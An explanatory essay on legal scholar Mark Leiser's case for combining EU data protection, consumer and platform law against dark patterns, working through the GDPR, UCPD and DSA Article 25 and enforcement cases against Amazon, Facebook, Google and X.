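# Mark Leiser's case for regulatory pluralism in governing dark patterns and manipulative technology

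## Dark patterns, the EU laws that apply to them, and Leiser's view of regulation

A dark pattern is a design in a website or app that leads people into choices they would not otherwise have made. One example is Amazon's old procedure for cancelling Prime, its paid membership. Consumer groups complained of complicated menus, skewed wording, confusing choices and warnings, according to Silicon Republic's *Amazon to let Prime users unsubscribe in two clicks* (2022). In July 2022 Amazon agreed to let members in the European Union cancel in two clicks, through a clear button. The legal reason, according to the European Commission's *Amazon Prime changes its cancellation practices to comply with EU consumer rules* (2022), was that the old procedure did not comply with the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which bans unfair treatment of consumers by businesses. Mark Leiser, a legal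 scholar, argues that no single law can deal with dark patterns and that regulators should use several together.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over the same membership scheme, alleging that it used confusing screens to enroll people in Prime without their knowledge and then made it difficult for them to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for a civil penalty of $1 billion and a further $1.5 billion. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that neither the company nor the two executives also sued by the FTC admitted guilt.

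Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. In Deceptive Patterns' *Diving into the world of deception*, Brignull traces the idea to the "design patterns" that interface designers reuse, such as the sign-in box with username and password fields. Designers also called common mistakes "antipatterns". Neither term described a design that worked as the business wanted but harmed the user.

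Brignull's own example is a 2010 sign-up form for *Wired* magazine, with four rows of tick-boxes about marketing messages. A tick meant yes in the first and third rows but no in the second and fourth, so anyone who ticked every box or left every box empty had agreed to something. Brignull says this trick has since become illegal under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The obstructive cancellation page therefore broke consumer law, while the confusing form would now break data protection law, although both worked by wearing down the user's attention.

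The 2010 definition described an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things", so the designer's intention is part of the test. Brignull now considers it a little out of date and prefers the term "deceptive pattern". Legislators have since put more weight on effects. A recital of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so under that wording a regulator need not prove the designer's intent. *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis* (Leiser and Santos, 2024) also defines dark patterns by their result.

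They use "dark patterns" and "deceptive design" interchangeably, and apply both terms to more than the interface a user sees. They argue that some manipulation sits in the system architecture, meaning the code, data flows and algorithms beneath the interface. Deceptive design in Leiser's sense therefore also includes profiling and algorithms that no user could inspect. Their three tiers of visible, darker and darkest patterns rank designs by how hard they are to detect.

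### Leiser's career

Leiser took a law degree in 2010 and a doctorate in 2018 at the University of Strathclyde, according to the Riga Graduate School of Law. Leiser taught at the London School of Economics and the University of Leicester before becoming an assistant professor, at Leiden Law School from July 2018 and at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam from 2022 to 2024. According to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Mark Leiser*, Leiser is the legal expert behind Brignull's website and its database of enforcement cases, and has advised on the law of deceptive design since 2018. Cristiana Santos, co-author of the 2024 article, and Kosha Doshi also joined the website. The site is meant to let someone who looks up a pattern also find the US or EU laws it breaks and any enforcement that has followed, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Epilogue*. A more recent profile on Deceptive Patterns describes Leiser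 as a consultant and a visiting professor in Riga.

The case for combining laws goes back to Leiser's *'Dark Patterns'* (2020), which proposed using the strengths of data protection law and consumer law to make up for each other's weaknesses. Leiser calls this approach regulatory pluralism. Leiser followed the paper with a book, *Dark Patterns, Deceptive Design and the Law* (Bloomsbury, 2025). Brignull's website, Deceptive Patterns, dates the book to 21 August 2025 on one page and to 18 September on its *Read the books* page.

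### Four EU laws

Four laws matter most to the argument. The GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act are EU regulations that apply directly in every member state. The UCPD is a directive, which each state has to write into its own law.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it protects | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | People's personal data and their rights over it | National data protection authorities |
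| UCPD | Businesses that deal with consumers | Consumers' economic interests, including their freedom to decide | National consumer authorities and courts |
| DSA | Online intermediaries; its ban on manipulative interfaces (Article 25) binds online platforms | People who use those services | National Digital Services Coordinators; the European Commission for the largest platforms |
| AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Mainly national market surveillance authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose models |

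All four laws can apply to a single screen. Suppose that a large shopping platform uses an AI system to choose the timing and wording of a subscription offer based on what a customer has browsed. That customer is a consumer, a platform user, a person whose data the company processes and a person whom the AI system is used to influence. Several authorities may then have jurisdiction over the same design, each looking for a different violation. *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* notes that member states already pursue dark patterns through both data protection and consumer authorities.

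### Who regulates, in Leiser and Murray's account

In earlier work, Leiser asked the more general question of who regulates digital technology. He answers it most fully in *The role of non-state actors and institutions* (Leiser and Murray, 2016), a chapter he wrote with Andrew Murray, a scholar of internet regulation, for the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology*.

Leiser and Murray begin with a model from cybernetics, the study of control systems. To regulate anything, an authority must be able to set a standard, gather information about who departs from it, and change the behaviour of those who do. Under the broad definition they accept, any intentional use of authority can count as regulation if it has these three parts, and law is only one of the available means. Lawyers often use the word more narrowly, for deliberate acts of the state.

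The Prime case fits the model quite well, but it also shows why an account of regulation that covers only the state is incomplete. The UCPD set the standard and the two-click button was the correction, but much of the information came from outside government. The European Commission acted after a complaint by the European Consumer Organisation, the Norwegian Consumer Council and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue. According to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025), the American case also drew on practices that campaigners had highlighted more than four years earlier. EPIC, a US privacy group, was one of those campaigners and has an interest in claiming credit, but events in Europe followed much the same sequence.

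This wider view, called decentred governance, holds that regulation comes from many public and private actors, not only the state. Leiser and Murray take it chiefly from the regulation theorist Julia Black, who gave two reasons for it. First, social problems arise from many interacting causes, which no single body fully understands. Second, other actors influence and constrain governments as much as governments influence them.

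They add to this a scheme from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who identified four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets, and architecture. If someone wants to leave a subscription, law may give them a right to cancel. Norms affect whether cancelling feels acceptable, and the market sets the price of staying. Architecture, which online means code, determines whether there is a cancel button and how many screens come before it. Lessig regarded code as the most important of the four in digital settings, because people can rewrite almost every feature of such an environment and because code can make an act impossible.

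Lessig called statutes "East Coast code", after Washington, and software "West Coast code", after the technology industry. The two may support each other, operate in parallel or conflict. Tim Wu, another legal scholar whom Leiser and Murray quote, pointed out in 2003 that code can also shape behaviour "into legally advantageous forms". His description fits manipulative consent banners well, because the company needs a record of the user's agreement and designs the screen that produces it.

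Leiser and Murray sort the non-state actors into four groups. Business actors include software makers such as Microsoft and Google, hardware firms and media companies. Transnational multistate actors are bodies such as the EU and the United Nations. Transnational private actors include ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, and the World Wide Web Consortium, a technical standards body. Civil society groups, such as Privacy International, cannot make rules and rely on steady pressure.

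The authors write that none of these four groups can directly make policy or law or develop the "underlying architectures of control", and that each works by gaining access to those who can. But a few lines later they write that business actors with access to software "may directly manipulate design or code to their advantage". The second statement is surely the right one for Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and it is the one that matters for dark patterns.

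Leiser and Murray illustrate this with the case of Microsoft, which had bundled its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. Microsoft reached a settlement with the European Commission over the practice in 2009, but in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million for failing to implement the settlement correctly and on time. A bundled version had reached some 15 million people in the EU in error. The remedy depended on software that Microsoft itself had to ship. Leiser and Murray judge the European intervention a success, citing the browser's fall from nearly 97 per cent of the global market in 2002 to 9.5 per cent in 2016. They concede that much of the change came from smartphones and tablets. On desktop computers, Microsoft's browsers still had about 26 per cent. The figures are consistent with an effective remedy but cannot show how much of the decline it caused.

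### Digital Rights Ireland and the Data Retention Directive

The civil society case study follows a campaign against the Data Retention Directive of 2006, which required telephone and internet companies to keep data about their customers' communications so that authorities could use it to investigate and prosecute serious crime.

National courts dealt with it first. In Bulgaria, an advocacy group called the Access to Information Program sued, and the Supreme Administrative Court annulled a rule that had let the Interior Ministry access retained data through a computer terminal and let security services access it without a court's permission. Romania's Constitutional Court found the national implementing law unconstitutional in 2009. In Germany, more than 30,000 citizens brought a case, and the highest court halted implementation because it violated their right to privacy.

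Each of these rulings dealt with one country's version of the rules. Digital Rights Ireland, an advocacy group, challenged the European legal basis. The Irish government asked the High Court to make the group pay money into court in advance to cover the state's costs if the group lost. High Court litigation is expensive, so such an order could have ended the case before it was heard. The judge refused in 2010, reasoning that modern surveillance had obvious potential for abuse without sufficient safeguards and that the legislation merited closer scrutiny.

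Meanwhile the EU was drawing up reforms, including a shorter retention period. According to its own figures, the authorities made about 67 per cent of their requests within three months and 89 per cent within six, which weakened the case for keeping the data much longer. The Irish challenge reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which declared the Directive invalid in 2014.

Leiser and Murray rightly treat this as an example of civil society checking the power of the state. But Digital Rights Ireland had no power to compel anyone. It identified a conflict with fundamental rights and brought it before judges, who supplied both the standard and the correction. If the High Court had made the costs order, the challenge might have failed for lack of money, however strong its legal arguments were. The case therefore supports a fairly modest version of decentred governance, in which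 private groups do part of the regulator's work but a public institution still has to finish it.

The authors conclude cautiously about legitimacy. They report the legal theorist Gunther Teubner's charge that private rulemaking lets private interests into lawmaking unfiltered, a form of "structural corruption", and the opposing view that private ordering is the most legitimate and effective way to run the online world. They do not choose between the two views, but they say that the complexity of internet regulation creates legal uncertainty and openings for non-state actors to abuse their power, so the balance between private and public bodies needs continual assessment.

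They are more definite about effectiveness. They argue that regulators who need fine-grained control of a particular service mostly rely on contract law, and that statutory control of non-state actors remains a "last resort", rare and mostly indirect because it is costly and complex. They expected decentred control to stay at the heart of online regulation for some time. That forecast has been only partly right. Private companies still write the rules of their own services, but the DSA and the AI Act are statutes that directly address the design and use of technology.

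### From governance theory to dark patterns

Under this theory, a firm that uses dark patterns is regulated by law but also regulates its users, because it writes the code that steers them. Users can exercise a legal right to refuse or cancel only through a screen the firm designs, and the firm can comply with the words of a rule while designing against the rule's purpose. The firm also knows far more than any authority about how its design works, which makes gathering information the hardest part of regulation to secure.

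Leiser and Murray do not draw this conclusion. They mention theories of regulation that work on human biases, including the "nudge" tradition associated with Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, but say they leave them aside because their subject is technology and technological actors. One of their examples comes close, however. In 2014 the British government tried to govern by changing a default when it pressed internet providers to block adult content unless a customer opted in. The filters also blocked sites about sex education and sexual health, and Leiser and Murray suggest that parents came to rely on them too much.

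In a research poster from his time at Leiden, *Rationality's role in the online environment*, Leiser asks whether the models of Lessig and Murray can adequately regulate "online deceptive practices", and he is sceptical. Lessig pictured the regulated individual as a "pathetic dot" on which the four constraints act. Leiser objects that this dot is a rational actor, whereas real users rely on heuristics, or mental short cuts. They do not calculate the risks when they enter a contract or share personal data online, and companies worked this out before regulators did. Leiser wants lawmakers to study both the type of decision and the environment in which people make it, and to compensate where users are likely to act less than rationally.

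So Leiser did connect governance theory with online deception, mainly to criticise the theory. The poster lists unfair commercial practices and the GDPR, the two fields that the 2020 paper combines, among its practical applications, but it never mentions dark patterns. The claim that regulatory pluralism grew out of decentred governance is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. The two ideas also differ, since decentred governance is about the number of actors who regulate and pluralism in the 2020 paper is about the number of legal regimes. A state could use several regimes at once without giving any private body a role.

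## Why Leiser combines data protection with consumer law

Leiser observed in the 2020 paper that a business using a dark pattern typically wants the user either to let it process personal data or to agree to a contract. EU data protection law governs the first and consumer law the second. Both regimes have rules on fairness and transparency, and a business can pursue both aims on one screen. Leiser therefore argues for regulatory pluralism by comparing the two regimes and how authorities enforce them.

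The later version, a 2022 handbook chapter, reaches the same conclusion as the 2020 version but is more exact about what each regime contributes. Leiser argues that the GDPR's principle of data protection by design could be useful against dark patterns, but that the lack of clarity about what counts as fair undermines the regulation's ability to deal with them. Consumer law, he writes, has a "significantly further developed" idea of fairness.

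Leiser's argument works only if each regime has something the other lacks. If consumer law covered the same conduct as the GDPR and had a better fairness test and better enforcement, regulators would gain nothing by adding the GDPR.

### Two ideas of fairness

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner", but the regulation does not define "fairly". An authority that wants to call a consent screen unfair must first decide what counts as unfair, and the company can contest that interpretation.

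Article 25, on data protection by design, is more concrete, and Leiser finds it more promising than the fairness principle. An organisation must build the data protection principles into its systems when it chooses how to process data, and its default settings must limit processing to what each purpose needs. An authority can therefore examine a design before it deceives anyone. But the duty falls on the organisation that controls the processing, not on the firm that sold it the consent screen. The GDPR also sets a lower maximum fine for breaching Article 25 than for breaching the fairness principle. The limits are €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for Article 25 and €20 million or 4 per cent for the fairness principle, whichever is higher in each case.

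Leiser and Mireille Caruana's *Dark Patterns: Light to be found in Europe's Consumer Protection Regime* (2021) gives the fullest account of the consumer side. Under the UCPD's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include paying for a product, keeping it, exercising a contractual right and deciding not to act.

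The Directive describes two kinds of unfair practice in more detail. A misleading practice contains false information, omits material information, or deceives through its overall presentation even when every statement in it is correct. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. The Directive names "persistence" and "onerous" barriers to leaving a contract as signs of aggression, and Leiser and Caruana match these to two known dark patterns, repeated pop-ups and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Authorities do not have to prove the designer's intent, which Leiser and Caruana compare to strict liability.

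All this gives an authority much more to work with than the word "fairly". The weak point is the Directive's average-consumer test, which presumes that consumers are reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Many dark patterns succeed because users in a hurry are none of these things. Leiser had criticised Lessig for assuming a rational actor, and this test makes a similar assumption.

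Leiser and Caruana try to avoid this problem by using the rule on vulnerable consumers. When a practice affects people who are especially susceptible because of age, infirmity or credulity, authorities judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. Leiser and Caruana treat credulity as a matter of circumstances, so that any consumer could belong to the group. That reading fits the text poorly, because the rule refers to a "clearly identifiable group" and the people affected by a false countdown timer that works on nearly everyone are not such a group.

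An Italian case shows that the developed test can still be uncertain. In 2018 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined Facebook €10 million over its use of subscribers' data. Facebook had pre-selected the broadest possible consent to sharing data with other websites and apps, and users who tried to limit that consent faced significant restrictions. The authority found that this was undue influence and therefore an aggressive practice. In January 2020 an administrative court in Rome annulled that finding and halved the fine.

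Leiser and Caruana also suggest that professional codes could help define diligence. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, tells its members to avoid harm and to be transparent about what their systems do. Under the UCPD, breaking a code that a trader has firmly committed to follow can count as misleading consumers. This would give private bodies a part in setting the legal standard, consistent with decentred governance. But the codes mostly bind individual designers rather than the companies that employ them, which are the ones bound by the UCPD.

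### A travel site with two pre-ticked boxes

Suppose a travel site sells a flight for €200. On the payment page, one pre-ticked box adds insurance for €20 and another lets the site share the passenger's details with advertising partners. The passenger pays without noticing either. The Consumer Rights Directive, which governs how traders conclude contracts with consumers, covers the first box, and the GDPR covers the second.

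| | Insurance box | Data-sharing box |
|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | Consumer Rights Directive, Article 22: extra payments need express consent; possibly the UCPD as well | GDPR, Articles 4, 6 and 7: consent needs a clear affirmative act, so the site has no valid consent for the sharing; possibly the UCPD as well |
| Who can complain | The passenger, consumer organisations and, under the UCPD, competitors | The passenger, or an organisation that the passenger mandates; other organisations where national law allows it |
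| Who decides | The national consumer authority or a court | The national data protection authority or a court |
| Remedy | Repayment of the €20; an order to stop; compensation under the UCPD | An order to stop and to erase the data; compensation for damage |
| Maximum fine | Set by each state, but at least 4 per cent of turnover in the states concerned when authorities act together | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

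The passenger can recover the €20 without proving any deception, because the default setting is itself the breach. An authority could also treat the box as an unfair practice. In 2012 the Latvian consumer authority found that the airline Air Baltic's pre-ticked boxes were aggressive and contrary to professional diligence.

The GDPR does not cover the €20, but consumer law does cover the data-sharing box. Leiser and Caruana argue that a trader who does not clearly disclose the commercial use of personal data omits material information and so misleads the consumer. In an Italian case decided in 2017, WhatsApp argued that transferring users' data was not a commercial practice. The authority replied that competition and consumer law already recognised data as something users give in return for a service. A competitor of the travel site could therefore challenge the data-sharing box under the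 UCPD, although it would have to show a likely effect on a transactional decision. The GDPR requires no such proof, since a pre-ticked box is not consent whatever the passenger would have done.

The example supports Leiser's conclusion, mainly because of the remedies, where the two regimes differ most. Under consumer law the passenger gets the money back, while a data protection authority can order the site to erase the details and to tell the partners who received them. Fairness matters less here because reasonably precise rules cover both boxes. The broader tests matter when no specific rule covers the design. If the site left both boxes empty but asked the passenger about insurance on four successive screens, Article 22 would not apply, but an authority could use the UCPD's rules on persistence.

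Leiser and Caruana describe the penalties in consumer law as no weaker than those in the GDPR, pointing to the fines that Directive 2019/2161 added. But the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, while the Directive requires states to allow a maximum of at least 4 per cent of turnover in the states concerned. For a travel company with €1 billion in worldwide turnover and €100 million in those states, the GDPR ceiling is €40 million, and the consumer-law ceiling could be as low as €4 million. States must provide for the 4 per cent fine only in coordinated action by national authorities, and Leiser and Caruana report the European Consumer Organisation's view that this makes large fines less likely. The Directive did more for individual consumers, giving victims of unfair practices a right to compensation and, where relevant, to a lower price or an end to the contract.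 These rules have applied since May 2022.

### Whether one regime would do

Leiser's own work provides the best support for relying on one regime. Leiser and Caruana write that consumer law is "perfectly capable of standing on its own as a powerful enforcer" and that in some instances it gives more protection than the GDPR. They consider it better suited to examining how a firm obtained the user's agreement. Consumer law also applies to personal data, as the travel example shows, and it lets competitors sue.

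Advocates of a single regime can argue that companies would have one test to design for, courts would develop one line of precedent, and authorities would spend less time deciding who should handle a case. Leiser and Caruana say that poor enforcement is possibly the hardest problem in consumer law. A government with a limited budget may achieve more by giving one authority enough investigators than by asking two understaffed authorities to coordinate. King (2025), in *Protecting User Autonomy in the Digital Age*, criticises the overlapping EU laws as fragmented and inconsistent. EuroCommerce, which represents retailers, has asked for stronger and smarter enforcement of consumer law, according to EUbusiness' *EuroCommerce calls for stronger and smarter enforcement of Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Its members have an interest in how authorities enforce these rules, but that does not invalidate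 the point about enforcement.

Still, consumer law cannot replace the GDPR. It protects people only when they deal with businesses as consumers, so it does not help an employee whose employer uses software to extract consent, or a citizen using a public authority's website. The UCPD also excludes practices that do not affect consumers' economic interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a right in itself and requires an independent authority to oversee it. Even if the EU made consumer law its main tool against dark patterns and kept the GDPR in reserve, it would still need to decide how the two regimes fit together.

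Other scholars have moved towards Leiser's position. Yi and Li (2024), in *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation*, reviewed 65 studies and called legal pluralism a promising change in regulation. *AI and Consumer Protection*, a 2025 handbook chapter, warns against applying consumer law in isolation. This academic support is not evidence that pluralism reduces the number of dark patterns, and only 10 of the 50 law papers that Yi and Li reviewed were empirical. Yi and Li also identify obstacles that a second regime does not remove, such as how hard it is to say which designs are wrong and to prove a harm that a court will recognise.

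### Consumer groups and data protection claims

The 2021 article contrasts the two bodies of law partly on who may sue. EU consumer law requires member states to let consumer organisations bring cases, while the GDPR lets each state decide whether organisations may act without a mandate from the people affected.

The Court of Justice ruled on this option on 28 April 2022, in case C-319/20. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations had sued Meta over free games in Facebook's App Center. Players who used a game allowed the company behind it to collect their personal data and publish on their behalf. Germany's Federal Court of Justice thought the claim was well founded but doubted whether the federation could still bring it now that the GDPR was in force.

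The GDPR does not prevent a member state from letting a consumer association sue over data processing without a mandate and without identifying a particular victim, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Consumer protection associations may bring representative actions* (2022). The association may base its claim on the law of unfair commercial practices if the processing is liable to affect people's rights under the GDPR. The Court considered such actions again in 2024, in the same dispute, as SCL's *Consumer protection associations may bring legal proceedings* (2024) reported.

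This is close to what Leiser had proposed, since the claimant comes from consumer law and the standard from the GDPR. Whether such a claim is available depends on national law, however, so the travel site might face one in Germany but not in a state that has never adopted the option. Verfassungsblog's *GDPR Collective Litigation Against Facebook* (2022) adds that the Court did not explain how the GDPR's rule fits with the EU's newer directive on representative actions.

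### Coordination, conflicting standards and double punishment

Case C-252/21 arose from a 2019 decision by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, that Facebook had abused its dominant position through the way it collected and combined users' data. Meta's challenge raised the question of whether a competition authority could rule on the GDPR.

The Court held in July 2023 that a competition authority could find a GDPR breach as part of an inquiry into abuse of dominance. The competition authority must take account of any decision or investigation by the data protection authority, according to the Court's press release, republished by IEU Monitoring (2023). Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023) explains that it must also consult the data protection authority and does not take over GDPR enforcement. If the data protection authority or the Court has already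 ruled on the conduct, the competition authority may not depart from that ruling, but it may draw its own conclusions under competition law.

Parona (2024), in *Addressing the Interplay Between Competition Law and Data Protection Law*, sees the judgment as a shift from separate regimes to complementary ones. The judgment concerned competition law, so extending it to consumer authorities is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the Court relied on the duty of sincere cooperation, which binds public authorities in general. If it holds, a consumer authority that doubted the travel site's data-sharing box would have to consult the data protection authority before calling the consent invalid. The case also shows how slow coordination can be. More than four years after the 2019 decision, the Bundeskartellamt could announce only, in *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding*, that the German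 proceedings would now continue.

Data protection and consumer law can set different standards without conflicting. Under the UCPD, a court might decide that a site misled nobody because an observant consumer would have seen the pre-ticked data box, while the GDPR would still treat the consent as invalid. The site can comply with both laws by leaving the box unticked. The laws would conflict only if one required what the other prohibited, and the UCPD then gives way to more specific EU rules on unfair practices. Companies still face an added burden, because clearance from one authority does not protect them from the other.

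A more serious objection is that companies could be punished twice for the same offence, which Article 50 of the Charter forbids. Fining the travel site under consumer law for the insurance and under the GDPR for the data sharing would probably not breach that rule, because these are separate acts. But it could be a breach if both authorities fined the site for the data box. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may pursue the same facts under different laws, provided that the law makes this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty matches the seriousness of the conduct. In a 2023 case about Volkswagen, the Court held that the ban on double punishment can also cover fines for unfair commercial practices.

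The law therefore requires authorities to coordinate if they fine the same conduct under both regimes. EU law provides one network for consumer authorities and another for data protection authorities, but neither has a full joint procedure for cases that fall under both regimes.

In October 2026 the EU member states agreed their position on amending the GDPR, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI systems on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest", according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). It is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. If it passes, the travel site could train a recommendation system on its passengers' data without showing them a consent box, so the consumer-law duty to disclose the commercial use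 of data would matter more.

The other reform would change who enforces consumer law. At present the European Commission can coordinate national authorities but cannot enforce these rules directly. In November 2026, alongside the proposed Digital Fairness Act, it asked for power to investigate large consumer cases itself and to impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reported. The new power would remove much of the difference in fines between the two regimes. In a case as large as Facebook's, the Commission might then pursue a company under consumer law while a national authority pursued it under the GDPR.

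## Platform law and manipulation beneath the interface

Passengers and investigators can see the travel site's pre-ticked boxes on the screen. Leiser and Santos wanted to know whether authorities also catch manipulation that nobody can see. They gathered about 118 decisions by data protection, consumer and competition authorities, up to the end of January 2023, and sorted the practices in them by how hard they are to detect.

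Anyone who inspects the screen can see visible patterns, such as a misleading countdown clock that hurries people into buying. Darker patterns take some investigation to find. One website classed third-party cookies as technically essential, so they stayed in place even after the user clicked "reject all". The darkest patterns are in the system architecture, and finding them takes technical analysis or information from inside the company. An example is a recommender system that uses someone's past behaviour to steer them into purchases they would not otherwise make.

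Leiser and Santos divide the darkest tier into deterministic and stochastic systems. A deterministic system follows a fixed logic, so an outside auditor with access to the code could work out why a user saw a particular offer. A stochastic system can give different outputs for the same input, and even its developers may be unable to explain them. Leiser and Santos are thinking mainly of machine learning.

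This division conflates being unpredictable with being hard to explain. A trained neural network can be impossible to explain even if it returns the same output every time, and a program that picks one of two banners at random is easy to understand. They also list "shadow profiling" as stochastic, although a company needs no randomness to build hidden profiles. Regulators would do better to ask whether anyone can explain what the system does.

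### What the missing cases show

The decisions involved many visible and darker patterns but none of the darkest. Leiser and Santos conclude that the GDPR, the UCPD and the e-Privacy Directive, which governs cookies, deal adequately with visible and darker patterns but not yet with the darkest.

The study does not provide enough evidence for the last part of that conclusion. The sample was not exhaustive, and it leaned towards data protection decisions because they were easier to find. The authors labelled the decisions themselves, using a list of dark patterns from the OECD, and did not count how many involved each type. They accept that the missing cases may reflect a lack of evidence or of enforcement capacity. An authority without engineers will bring few cases about algorithms, even if the law covers them well. The sample also ends seven months before the DSA began to apply to the first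 very large platforms.

Leiser and Santos's result also depends on how they sort the cases. When cookies remain after a user clicks "reject all", the code does not carry out the choice the user made on the screen. They call this a darker pattern. Yet their main real example of a darkest pattern involves the same kind of mismatch. Google kept storing users' time-stamped locations after they had turned location tracking off. If Leiser and Santos had put the cookie cases in the same tier as the Google case, they would have found several enforcement decisions on the darkest patterns.

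Google agreed in November 2022 to pay nearly $392 million to settle the location claims brought by 40 US states. The states alleged under their general consumer protection laws that Google had misled users, because turning off the Location History setting did not stop a separate setting, Web & App Activity, from recording where they were. The states therefore used laws that don't mention algorithms to challenge a design in the system architecture. Arizona had sued separately, and *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* mentions an expert report in that case by the design researcher Colin Gray, one of the paper's authors.

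The states' case against Google ended in a settlement without a ruling, and it was brought under American consumer law rather than the UCPD, though both prohibit misleading people. More importantly, the states could compare what a setting appeared to do with what Google stored, and this approach would be harder to use against a recommender system that makes no promise to its users.

### Article 25 of the DSA and its exclusion

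Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. It protects business users as well as consumers. But it applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store content for their users and spread it to the public, so it doesn't cover a shop's own website or a search engine. Small platforms are exempt.

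Leiser and Santos think the DSA's wording suits ordinary graphical interfaces and seems to miss the darkest patterns. A recital mentions an interface's "functionalities", and they suggest that courts could interpret that word to cover algorithms and data practices, but only with some creativity. That interpretation may be easier than they think, because the DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps.

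The larger difficulty is that Article 25 does not apply to practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR, and the DSA does not define "covered". On a broad reading, it means any practice those laws govern. Article 25 would then hardly ever benefit consumers, since almost every design a business shows them is a commercial practice under the UCPD. On a narrow reading, it means only practices those laws forbid, so Article 25 can still prohibit a design that they allow.

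Leiser and Santos note that almost all known dark patterns fall under the older laws. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, likewise finds that the UCPD is so broad that it leaves limited room for the DSA, and warns that authorities may rely on the UCPD's case-by-case analysis despite the clear new ban. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives the UCPD priority and applies Article 25 to manipulative designs "not addressed by" the UCPD or the GDPR, but "addressed" is as undefined as "covered", the word Article 25 uses.

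Leiser and Santos name infinite scroll, autoplay and nagging as designs that the older laws might not cover. Nagging is a weak example because their sample includes data protection decisions against companies that kept sending marketing messages after people had objected, and Leiser and Caruana had already matched repeated pop-ups to the UCPD's rule on persistence. That leaves Article 25 to cover nagging that concerns neither personal data nor a transaction, such as daily prompts to follow more accounts, and nagging aimed at businesses that sell through a marketplace.

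However, Article 25 lists repeated pop-ups and services that are harder to leave than to join among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines. Consumers often encounter both. Legislators are unlikely to have chosen these examples for a rule that was not meant to help consumers, which favours the narrow reading.

Infinite scroll is a better test of the two readings. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a transactional decision, even though the user isn't buying or consenting to anything. On the broad reading, that alone would remove infinite scroll from Article 25, even if no consumer authority ever found it unfair. On the narrow reading, Article 25 would stop applying only if the design breached the UCPD. The broad reading would oddly give a shop selling through a platform more protection under the DSA than the shop's customers.

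Two other laws contain narrower bans. The Digital Markets Act stops "gatekeepers", the most powerful platform companies, from using interface design to undermine their duties under that law, for example by making a choice unduly difficult. The Data Act sets similar limits on companies that hold or receive data from connected products when users decide whether to share that data. Leiser and Santos say both laws address the interface on their face, but argue that they could extend to the system architecture.

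### X's blue checkmarks

The Commission enforced Article 25 against X, formerly Twitter, on 5 December 2025. It fined X €120 million, including €45 million for the blue checkmarks, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

From 2009, Twitter gave the checkmark to well-known people after confirming their identity. In November 2022, under new ownership, it began selling the checkmark as part of a $7.99 monthly subscription and left the design almost unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) estimates that reviewers spent on average no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that anyone who wanted to know what the checkmark now meant had to go through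 three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page.

While the case was still open, Leiser and Santos described it as being about false claims that celebrities were paying for the checkmark. The Commission eventually reasoned that the badge and the word "verified" led users to believe that X had meaningfully checked the account.

X objected that the European Commission was stretching the word "decision", since a user who merely sees a badge is not deciding anything. The Commission answered that Article 25 excludes practices under the UCPD, so its "decisions" must go beyond the economic ones in that Directive and include a user's judgement about whether an account is authentic. On this reading, Article 25 covers conduct that the UCPD does not, on services where people mostly read and watch. But the Commission also found that X used the checkmark's old meaning to sell subscriptions, which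 looks like a commercial practice aimed at consumers. The Commission did not explain why the UCPD would not cover that conduct.

X also complained that nobody had tested whether its average user was deceived. The Commission replied that such tests would be a disproportionate burden in a straightforward case. It drew on the UCPD, which lets authorities judge the average consumer's reaction without a survey. Leiser and Santos had criticised the DSA for leaving unclear which kind of user authorities should consider. The Commission filled part of that gap with consumer law, which is roughly what Leiser's regulatory pluralism recommends.

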